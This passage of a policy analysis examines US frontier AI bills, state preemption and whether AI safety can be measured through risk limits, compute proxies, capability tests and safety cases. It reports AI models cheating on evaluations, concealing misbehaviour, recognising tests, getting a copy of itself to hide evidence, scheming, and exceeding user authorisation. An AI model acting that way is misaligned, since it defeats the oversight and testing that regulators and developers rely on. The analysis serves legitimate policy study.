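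Raising the threshold would be useful if computing became so cheap that hundreds of harmless firms crossed it, as office boilers crossed the permit limit for carbon dioxide. The sponsors may also have wanted to reassure small companies that an official could not extend the law to them. But under the Supreme Court's ruling on those permits, an agency may not reinterpret a statute to correct an unworkable number. If the threshold became too high, the statute would have to be amended by Congress, which has a poor record of correcting numbers without a crisis.

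### The state laws and the November revision

The July bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports on catastrophic risk. Its sponsors say this provision targets statutes like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue for the federal penalties.

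The ban on state laws would start on enactment, but large developers would not need a federal framework for another year, and the first verifiers would come even later. For at least a year, a developer in California might have no enforceable duty to publish a framework. The simplest remedy would be to keep each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

The June draft would have blocked more state laws, but only temporarily. According to Saxena, it would have suspended state laws on how companies build models, including two California laws on training data and on marking AI-generated content, for three years unless Congress renewed the ban. The July bill covers only catastrophic risk. After this change, the advocacy group Public Knowledge supported the bill, Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced. ARI complained that the narrower ban had no end date. Both reactions are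 fair, though a permanent ban on state rules is harder to justify when the federal replacement depends on an office without a budget.

Trahan has since changed her position. Targeted News Service reported that she released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November and promised the full text later. The new version would displace only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes her purpose as "to create a federal floor". If the federal deadline for reporting incidents stayed at 72 hours, it would replace California's fifteen-day deadline, but a state could still require a report within 48 hours.

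Companies would then face different rules in different states, which is what a national law was meant to prevent. But states could correct a federal mistake while Congress decided whether to act. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who joins his party's House leadership in January, has said he would reject any bill that barred states from setting stricter rules than the federal standard.

According to Politico, the update would also widen the duty to report incidents and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors with hardly any human help. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so from January she may be able to pass a bill through the House without Republican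 support. The bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for bipartisan agreement but thinks the scope and timing of any law are uncertain. If the July bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

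### Rival proposals

Other members of Congress, and one of the companies the law would cover, want the government to have power earlier or over more cases. The proposals differ most in who would decide how safe a model must be and who could act if it fell short.

| Proposal | Who sets the level of safety | Who can act, and when |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Congress in general terms; developers and verifiers for each model | The Commerce Secretary, once a catastrophic risk is imminent |
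| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody; the Homeland Security Department writes rules on the ability to shut systems down | The Homeland Security Department, after a reported incident |
| Amodei's outline | The law or a regulator, through mandatory thresholds | The government, before release |
| National AI Charter Act | The federal government, through its own tests | The federal government, by refusing approval before release |

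Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their most powerful systems, under rules due only 90 days after enactment. Companies would have to report serious incidents within fifteen days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The shutdown requirement is easier to specify than an acceptable level of risk because an inspector can test whether a shutdown works.

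The bill might not have covered the incident its sponsors were responding to. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents began their attack inside a test, using a model the company had not released. The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. If courts read that literally, a new model would be exempt in its first months, when people know least about it.

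Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline for legislation on 30 November. It would require companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with employee-like access. The government could block a model that failed independent safety tests. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* also describes mandatory safety thresholds and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

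The waiting period is close to a rule, because anyone with the company's records could count the days. The quality of the thresholds depends on who writes them, and an agency writing them would have the same trouble with time and staff as the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary. Amodei says his company already does many of these things, so it has an interest in a mandate that would cost it less than it would cost rivals that don't. The proposals may still be sound, but Congress should not rely on one developer's account of what is feasible.

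Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would go further with the National AI Charter Act, a framework she has not yet introduced as a bill. AI companies valued at $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. High-risk systems would have to pass government tests before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that the framework does not define "AI company", although the charter requirement depends on the term. Like Britain's offshore regime, the plan puts the burden of showing safety on the company, but it would need the largest testing staff of any of these proposals.

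Representative Greg Casar of Texas and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont have a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently. A ban works as a rule when people can tell what it covers. The medieval city in Schoenbrod's example could ban coal because everyone knew what coal was. Casar describes his target as AI "too powerful for humans to control", and nobody has an agreed test for that. Until someone supplies one, the ban could not apply to a particular model and would operate as a goal.

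The next Congress will probably have more proposals to choose from. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. In November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act.

### Federal testing without a statute

In the meantime, the federal government tests advanced models through the Commerce Department centre that the June draft would have put in charge. The centre recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under President Biden, leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compares AI oversight with car safety, where federal officials crash-test vehicles and set national standards. For AI, the government has largely trusted the industry to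 police itself.

The centre receives $10 million a year, a tenth of what the June draft would have authorised and about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now its acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

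Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Either could happen, because a president can change an informal arrangement at any time. President Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, and asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

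A statute would not automatically protect the testers, because the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would work for a Commerce Secretary who works for the president, much as the centre's staff do now. But the office would have duties that a court could enforce, including the 180-day deadlines, and the largest developers would have to publish at least a summary of what their verifiers found. Companies currently take the centre's tests voluntarily, and nobody can sue the centre if it stops reporting on them.

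The two parties still disagree about whether new law is the remedy. In early December, House Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and seek new security requirements after the summer's hacks. Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws, as Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*.

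## Whether an AI safety outcome can be defined and measured

The FRONTIER Act and its rivals all assume that someone can tell whether an AI model is safe enough. A limit on car exhaust works because an engineer can measure what leaves the tailpipe. A legislature that wanted to require a safety outcome from AI companies could choose among five main things to measure. The times in the table are approximate.

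| Outcome the law could require | What someone measures | Who measures it | How long the answer takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious harm | Deaths, injuries and damage | Investigators and courts | Years, or decades for rare disasters |
| A risk below a stated number | The estimated yearly chance of a disaster | The developer or an assessor, by calculation | Months to estimate, but far longer to confirm |
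| No dangerous capability without safeguards | Whether the model can do a specified dangerous thing | Usually the developer, sometimes with outside testers | Days or weeks |
| A passing test score | Performance on a fixed set of tasks | The developer, an outside tester or a government laboratory | Hours or days |
| An accepted safety case | Whether the developer's argument convinces a reviewer | A regulator, or a committee inside the company | Months |

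### Counting the harm

Under a law based on realised harm, a company would pay damages or lose its licence if its models hurt people. This suits harms that happen often, but a penalty after a catastrophe would come too late, and the company might not have enough money to compensate the victims. The cause could also be hard to prove. If a terrorist group used a chatbot, some textbooks and a trained chemist, investigators would have to work out whether the group would have failed without the chatbot.

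Regulators could count smaller incidents instead, as HSE does with gas leaks. But AI developers often discover that a model has misbehaved only if they monitor it closely. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and noted that it sometimes cheated and concealed its misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents, because this suggested that the company would catch worse behaviour too. If a law penalised each incident, a developer that monitored its models badly could have fewer recorded incidents than one that monitored them well.

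### A limit of one in ten thousand a year

A legislature could forbid any developer to run more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an event that kills more than fifty people. This limit would be the same for everyone, whereas the FRONTIER Act's test would allow a more useful model to be more dangerous. The limit would be as clear as a speed limit, but it would be much harder to tell whether a company is complying.

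If ten developers operate for five years, they accumulate 50 company-years. If each runs a disaster risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which is the limit, the chance that they have no disaster in that time is 99.5 per cent. If each runs a risk of 1 in 100, a hundred times the limit, the chance is 0.99^50, or about 60 per cent. A clean record is therefore likely either way. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after seeing a clean record, put the chance that the developers are within the limit at 0.995 ÷ (0.995 + 0.605), or about 62 per cent.

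A record with no disasters can be used to estimate an upper bound on the yearly risk. The usual bound is the risk at which such a record would have had only a 5 per cent chance, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of company-years. After 50 company-years the bound is about 6 per cent, or 600 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. A single disaster would be much stronger evidence about the risk, but the law is meant to prevent one. Without one, confirming that the risk is no higher than the limit would take about 30,000 company-years, or 3,000 years for ten developers. The models would change so much in that time that the early years would be poor evidence about the later ones.

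Engineers in other industries estimate the risk of a rare disaster by estimating the chance of each step that leads to it. For AI, an assessor might suppose that criminals make two serious attempts a year to get a model's help with a biological weapon. The assessor might also suppose that the safeguards fail in one attempt in ten, that one in fifty of those failures leads to a usable weapon, and that one usable weapon in forty kills more than fifty people. The yearly risk is then 2 × 1/10 × 1/50 × 1/40, or 1 in 10,000.

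If all four numbers were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, an error that HSE considers possible in such calculations, the true risk could be as high as about 1 in 120 or as low as 1 in 810,000. Testers can measure how often the safeguards fail, but the other three numbers are largely guesses about criminals. The calculation also covers only one route to disaster. Another is that a model escapes human control and kills people, and nobody has a record of past cases from which to estimate the chance of that.

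In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) expect that many of the quantitative methods used in older industries will work poorly for frontier AI. They also note that a standard risk assessment combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so even a negligible chance of human extinction appears to produce an infinite risk. They would avoid this by using the British test of what is reasonably practicable. A fixed limit on probability also avoids the problem, but requires someone to choose the limit.

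A duty to estimate the risk could still be useful, because a developer would have to write down its assumptions and others could dispute them. The estimate would work much less well as a legal limit, because a developer could comply by finding an assessor with more optimistic guesses.

### When a proxy drifts from its purpose

Lawmakers cannot measure danger directly, so they often regulate something that tends to go with it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law and AI, examines how this goes wrong. The term "misspecification" comes from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, assuming it would collect them by racing. The program instead learned to score more by driving in tight circles, picking up the same bonuses repeatedly while crashing into other boats.

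A law's purpose is like winning the race, and its proxy is like the points. Governance misspecification occurs when a legal rule relies on a proxy that does not serve the rule's purpose. Such a rule can be overinclusive, catching harmless conduct, or underinclusive, missing dangerous conduct. Some mismatch is acceptable, because a proxy such as a speed limit is much easier to follow and enforce than an order to drive safely.

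The institute's most relevant precedent for AI is US export controls on supercomputers, which rival countries might have used to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, so officials raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and, after several more increases, 85,000 million in 2000. By the late 1990s, buyers could also link many ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, which no limit on a single machine could prevent. The government nevertheless kept the measure until 2006.

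Officials had raised the number six times in about six years, but the control still failed because the problem was the choice of measure.

A proxy can also fail because lawmakers wrongly predict which technology people will use. In 1992 Congress required royalty payments on digital music recorders, expecting that digital tape would become common. The law's definitions left out recordings on computer hard drives. When the music industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the law did not cover the device, and acknowledged that the ruling would "effectively eviscerate" the statute.

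### Training compute in 2026

Most frontier AI laws use the number of computing operations in a model's training as their proxy. When lawmakers first proposed thresholds based on this number, developers made models more capable mainly by training them with more computing power, and about 99 per cent of that power went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the link between training compute and capability began to weaken in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason about a question before answering it.

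Models like o1 perform better when they use more computing to answer a question, but a training threshold doesn't count that computing. OpenAI's smaller o1-mini did better than many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 1047. By 2025, observers estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of training compute went into the stages after pretraining, and many expected that share to grow.

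Better algorithms and cheaper chips also make any fixed threshold go out of date, sometimes quickly. According to the institute, the cost of training a model to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021.

A statute or regulator has to decide whether a model's training total includes the computing used to generate artificial training data, to repeat a run that crashed, or to let the model keep learning after its release. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a model above the threshold that discovers a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a powerful successor below the threshold. A developer near the threshold has an incentive to answer these questions in whatever way lowers its total, and states with the same threshold could answer them differently.

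Lawmakers have kept the computing threshold anyway. The state laws count the computing used for fine-tuning, but not the computing a model uses to produce an answer. Their revenue tests and the FRONTIER Act's spending test move partway towards Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to base regulation on a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing. Spending is also a proxy, but an accountant can check it, and it remains relevant when developers change their methods. However, a small laboratory might copy a dangerous ability cheaply. Computing and spending are both reasonable triggers for deciding who has to test their models, but neither can show that a particular model is safe.

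AI companies have begun to suggest alternatives. In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory, "capability-based" national regulation (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Hours after Amodei published his outline, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed common standards that would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Under their plan, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed a set level of capability.

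To set the levels, they would combine other evaluations with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would therefore miss the same improvements that training compute misses. OpenAI has published its models' figures, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

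### Capability thresholds and the tests behind them

A capability threshold is more closely related to danger than a count of operations is, because it concerns what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and to apply safeguards even during development to a model that reaches Critical. A group of the company's own leaders recommends the safeguards, senior management approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process.

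A developer may not know whether its model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra "may meet" the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not need to resolve this uncertainty before tightening its safeguards, but a law would have to specify what a company must do when the evidence is mixed.

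GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to measure. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, based on how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected more cheating, such as exploiting flaws in the test environment or breaking a task's rules, than in any public model it had tested in the same way. The resulting time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts.

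| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Scoring every cheating attempt as a failure probably understates the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Scoring them all as successes probably overstates it. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement, and noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

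Suppose a statute required special safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours (a working week). GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method and covered under the other two. Whoever wrote the scoring instructions, perhaps in a technical annex that few legislators would read, would therefore decide whether the law covered the model.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. This was a reasonable judgment, but it shows that experts can reach a conclusion about a threshold even when the measurement meant to settle it has failed. The public also had to rely on an arrangement that METR said should not count as robust formal oversight. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post, and it had the legal right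 to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Models may also behave differently if they can tell that they are being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't establish that the model hid dangerous abilities, but METR warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR thinks outsiders cannot rule out such concealment with ordinary tests before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

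If models can recognise a test, good results become harder to interpret, as well as bad ones. Feakins and her co-authors cite research in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, cut the rate at which models schemed from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Before accepting the lower figure as proof of safety, a regulator would have to find out how much of the fall came from better behaviour and how much, if any, came from models recognising the test.

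### A test passed and a goal missed

The diesel scandals of the 1990s and 2010s followed a similar pattern, although the firms had deliberately programmed their products. The Clean Air Act limits nitrogen oxide emissions from new diesel cars, and manufacturers show in laboratory tests that their cars comply. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 with software that detected the test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

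Researchers outside the government, from West Virginia University working with the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, found high emissions when they tested two Volkswagens on the road. The EPA and California's air regulator, CARB, then investigated and demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted what it had done, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

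The EPA had faced nearly the same problem in the 1990s, when makers of heavy truck engines programmed them to pass the official test, which checked a set of specific speeds and engine loads, but to save fuel and pollute more on long drives. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, report that the engines emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The EPA sued in 1998, and the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, though they denied installing illegal devices. Volkswagen then used the same approach for nearly seven years before anyone caught it.

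Coglianese and Nash conclude that a performance-based rule can only be as effective as the test regulators use to check compliance, and that regulators must keep looking for ways firms might evade that test. The EPA began routinely screening for software that evades emissions tests only after the Volkswagen scandal became public.

A test can miss its goal even when nobody cheats. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, also by Coglianese, describes the first American airbags. The safety test used crash dummies the size of an average man, so manufacturers designed airbags to deploy with enough force to protect a person of that size. The airbags protected many people but killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators later required dummies of several sizes. Similarly, an AI test that uses only English-speaking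 beginners could miss what a model does for an expert or in another language.

The Volkswagen diesel case is a discouraging precedent for AI, because emissions are much easier to measure than catastrophic risk. Once someone tested two of the cars on the road, the gap between their laboratory results and their actual emissions was obvious. Testers cannot directly observe an AI model's chance of causing a catastrophe. Volkswagen also installed its cheating software on purpose, and American law already banned such software. An AI model may act differently during a test without anyone having intended it, so a ban on deliberate cheating by companies would not be enough.

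Regulators can still copy the method that exposed Volkswagen and have an independent party compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. This would help most with frequent faults such as deception or acting without permission. It could not show how a model would respond to a rare opportunity to do serious damage.

### Safety cases for frontier models

A safety case does not depend on a single number, and a reviewer can reject a weak step in the argument. Britain's offshore operators use safety cases, and researchers have been adapting the method to frontier AI since 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started a research programme on them.

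Researchers at the institute have sketched several kinds of argument. An inability argument is that a model cannot do the dangerous thing, such as carry out a new type of cyberattack. A control argument is that monitoring and restrictions would stop a model from causing harm even if it tried. Inability arguments rely heavily on capability tests, so they would be weak for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, whose testers could not settle on a score.

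OpenAI began to apply the idea to its own training in autumn 2026. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and then to public release.

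OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes act on bad results. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. However, OpenAI chose both the tests and the standard, and another developer could have released a similar model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether OpenAI's plan for safety cases would be enough, but thought that fully carrying it out would greatly improve on current practice.

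Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who come from the older field of safety engineering, criticise most AI safety cases for starting too late. Developers build a model, test it and then argue that it is safe to release because they found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this criticism because it applies during training. But a company that wrote its documents only to get a run restarted would still produce what safety engineers call "paper safety", which is paperwork that confirms a decision already made.

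Some AI researchers have a different objection. According to Feakins and her co-authors, Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. This resembles Leveson's complaint about one-sided evidence. Feakins and her co-authors reply that a proper safety case should gather evidence about risks throughout development, so making one need not conflict with collecting evidence. This depends on someone being willing to record the unfavourable evidence, which is less likely when the author of the case also wants to release the model.

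Reviewers also lack an agreed standard for frontier AI, whereas carmakers can follow an international standard that sets safety levels for particular components. Developers do not agree on which harms a safety case must cover or how much remaining risk is acceptable. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, which might help, though the companies would be writing their own standards.

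Few people outside the developers can examine the results. A hospital or bank that builds a product on a frontier model needs to know how safe the model is to argue that its own product is safe. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, found that frontier developers do not give their customers a safety case for the model that would support this argument. They also suggest that an inability to understand a highly advanced AI may itself be useful to know, since it could give a reviewer a reason to reject the developer's case.

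## Design conditions for an outcome-based AI mandate

Nobody can yet measure an AI model's catastrophic risk precisely, so a law that requires an acceptable level of risk depends on somebody's judgment. Whoever judges needs a legal duty they can apply, enough information, and the power to act on it. Lawyers, campaigners and AI researchers have proposed several conditions for such a law to work, and past laws offer evidence for and against each.

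### Duties that start before the regulator is ready

Schuett and colleagues want developers to have a general duty from the start, for example to ensure that "risks from frontier AI systems are reduced to an acceptable level". An official or court could order a developer to act while the detailed requirements were still being drafted. Britain's 1974 Act worked this way for employers. New Zealand's building code also bound builders immediately, but nobody could reliably tell whether a wall complied before it leaked.

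A vague duty may also expose a developer to punishment for guessing wrong about what the law requires, which was part of the case against the broad duties in Colorado and New York. The legislature can reduce this risk by having a court first order the developer to take a named precaution, and allowing a fine only if the developer refuses. HSE's notices to employers work in much the same way, although HSE can also prosecute without issuing one.

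A statute also needs a fallback rule in case the regulator misses its deadline, as American hazardous waste law shows. The EPA failed to issue standards for waste disposal sites by April 1978, as the law required. Campaigners and others sued that autumn. The court gave the agency until December 1979, then until autumn 1980, and was still giving it directions in April 1981, according to *State of Ill. v. Gorsuch* (1981). In 1984 Congress added fallbacks that would ban certain disposal methods outright if the EPA had not regulated them by the deadline. The Congressional Research Service judges such provisions fairly effective and notes that they can also penalise the agency, as in one statute that withheld part of some offices' budgets until they issued a rule. The FDA issued its food labelling rules on time, which supports this view. But a fallback can be weakened, as when the EPA postponed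 most of the paperwork required by the one for toxic air pollutants once the date arrived.

Developers would fear a fallback that banned all new models, but few people would expect it to be enforced, since Congress blocked the saccharin ban within months. A fallback that placed no burden on developers would reward delay. *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, by Mugdan and Adler, two EPA lawyers writing in a private capacity, describes a milder fallback that the 1984 law also included. Until the EPA wrote rules for businesses that produced small amounts of hazardous waste, those businesses had to follow interim requirements in the statute, including use of a standard tracking form. For AI, the equivalent might be outside testing and a waiting period before release. If these requirements were slightly more burdensome than the expected regulations, developers would have a reason to press the regulator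 to finish them.

### Choices for the legislature

After *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Could Just Say What It Delegates* (2026) therefore offers committees a standard clause for doing so. Under this clause, the Secretary "shall issue regulations" on a specific subject within 18 months, covering at least the listed items, and the power ends after ten years unless Congress renews it. The committee would also publish a list of every regulation it thinks the bill authorises. According to the foundation, no committee had changed how it drafts these powers by two years after the ruling.

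Some legislatures already do something similar. Montana requires each grant of power to specify what the agency's rules may and may not contain. Such detail can help in court, as when the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's telephone fund partly because Congress had described the fund's purposes and limits. But clear drafting does not ensure that an agency writes its rules on time. The European Union has standard clauses for delegating power to the Commission and a public register to track its use, yet the Commission still missed its deadline for guidelines on high-risk AI. The template's 18-month deadline is at least realistic, since the average federal rulemaking takes about a month less. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days.

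The legislature should also decide how much risk is acceptable and who pays to reduce it. This was Schoenbrod's central demand. Bull (2025) makes a more modest version of it in *The Once and Future Legislature*, written for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which favours tighter limits on agencies. Bull would have Congress decide how much to regulate and let agencies set the technical figures. He examined the statutes behind major regulations from 2014 and 2018 and concluded that Congress gives reasonably detailed instructions about half the time. In his example, Congress might order a limit on lead in drinking water that protects health and takes account of cost, and leave the number to the agency. This is still a goal by Schoenbrod's test, but with such an instruction the EPA would not have had to hide its calculations.

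Congress made this choice well when it set the 1977 limits on car emissions, but in the Delaney clause it chose zero risk and took decades to change that for pesticides. A numerical limit on catastrophic risk would be nearly impossible to check, so an AI statute could instead adopt a rule for deciding which safeguards to require. The British test of gross disproportion is the best candidate because it puts the cost on the developer and an official can apply it to one safeguard at a time.

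### A regulator that can check the answers

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that government examiners test models and inspect every covered developer from the start. ARI wants dedicated funding and special hiring powers, perhaps by using the more flexible pay rules of a national laboratory. Schuett and colleagues also call for regulators to urgently build capacity, because a regulator that cannot judge a developer's safety case has to accept or reject it blindly. HSE's specialists show the value of expert staff, but expertise does not guarantee success. The EPA missed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests for nearly seven years, even though it had already caught truck makers cheating on them.

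Examiners also need access to models, test results and incident records. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. ARI would copy the Federal Reserve, which keeps standing teams to supervise the largest banks. It would also require developers to report every quarter how much of their research their AI systems do, and to report any major change within four business days. Offshore inspectors in Britain can compare a platform with its safety case, which is how HSE found serious weaknesses in maintenance. An inspector had access to Piper Alpha weeks before the explosion, but his visit was too superficial.

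Developers should not have full control over which private verifiers check them. ARI thinks no healthy market in verifiers exists, so it proposes that the government do all the examinations at first. Once there were enough qualified verifiers for a particular danger, such as cyberattacks, each developer would undergo a government examination and one by a verifier of its choice. In a final phase, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, and verifiers would rotate. In every phase, only the government would decide whether a developer's standards were adequate.

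New Zealand's private certifiers are the obvious argument for this, since they depended on the builders they inspected. Council inspectors had less reason to fear losing business but missed the leaks too, so inspectors need skill as well as independence. ARI would also limit the share of a verifier's revenue that comes from any one developer. This limit would be hard to apply in a tiny market. If five developers paid a verifier equally, any limit below 20 per cent would force it to find other work.

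### When the law should expire

Adler and Walker (2020), in *Delegation and Time*, worry that agencies use old powers to solve problems that the legislature never considered. They recommend that Congress regularly renew the statutes that agencies work under, and sometimes set an expiry date to force itself to act. The critical choice is what happens at expiry. In their example, if the Clean Air Act expired, existing regulations would stay in force and citizens could still sue polluters, but the EPA could not issue new regulations or permits. Factories would want permits and environmental groups would want new limits, so both would press Congress to renew the law.

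Periodic reauthorisation has worked for the fees that the FDA collects from drug companies. Congress has renewed them every five years because a lapse would force the agency to lay off staff. In 1997 auditors estimated that a lapse would eliminate the equivalent of 700 full-time jobs. Reauthorisation has failed for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets. The authorisation for its spending expired in 2013, but Congress continued to fund it. By 2019 there were nearly 1,000 such expired authorisations across the government. Adler and Walker accept that renewing so many laws would take a great deal of Congress's time, and they reject a single expiry rule for every agency.

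ARI proposes that its whole scheme end after nine years unless Congress renews it, so developers could end it by blocking the renewal vote. An AI law should instead keep its duties in force at expiry and end only the power to write new regulations. Releases could then revert to the stricter interim standard, so that developers would also want a renewal. ARI's other safeguard, which is more useful between renewals, would have the regulator update its standards on a fixed cycle without ever exposing the public to more risk than the previous standards allowed.

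### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues combined several of these conditions in 2024. They advised governments to start with broad principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply them, and build regulators' expertise. Requirements would become more specific as good practice emerged, though some could be written as rules from the start, such as the kinds of information developers must report. Schuett and colleagues listed seven assumptions behind this advice and accepted that a legislature disputing any of them might prefer more rules.

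| Assumption in 2024 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Still true; the attack on Hugging Face may have fallen outside California's definition of a reportable incident |
| Many safety practices are new | Partly true; published safety frameworks are now common, but nobody agrees on how much risk is acceptable |
| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Mostly true, though government researchers have also developed methods for safety cases |
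| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Still true, although OpenAI cancelled a release after poor test results |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Still true, especially in the United States |
| Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules | Largely untested, because no American regulator has to accept or reject a framework |
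| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | True of their finances, but complaints about vagueness helped to defeat broad duties in two states |

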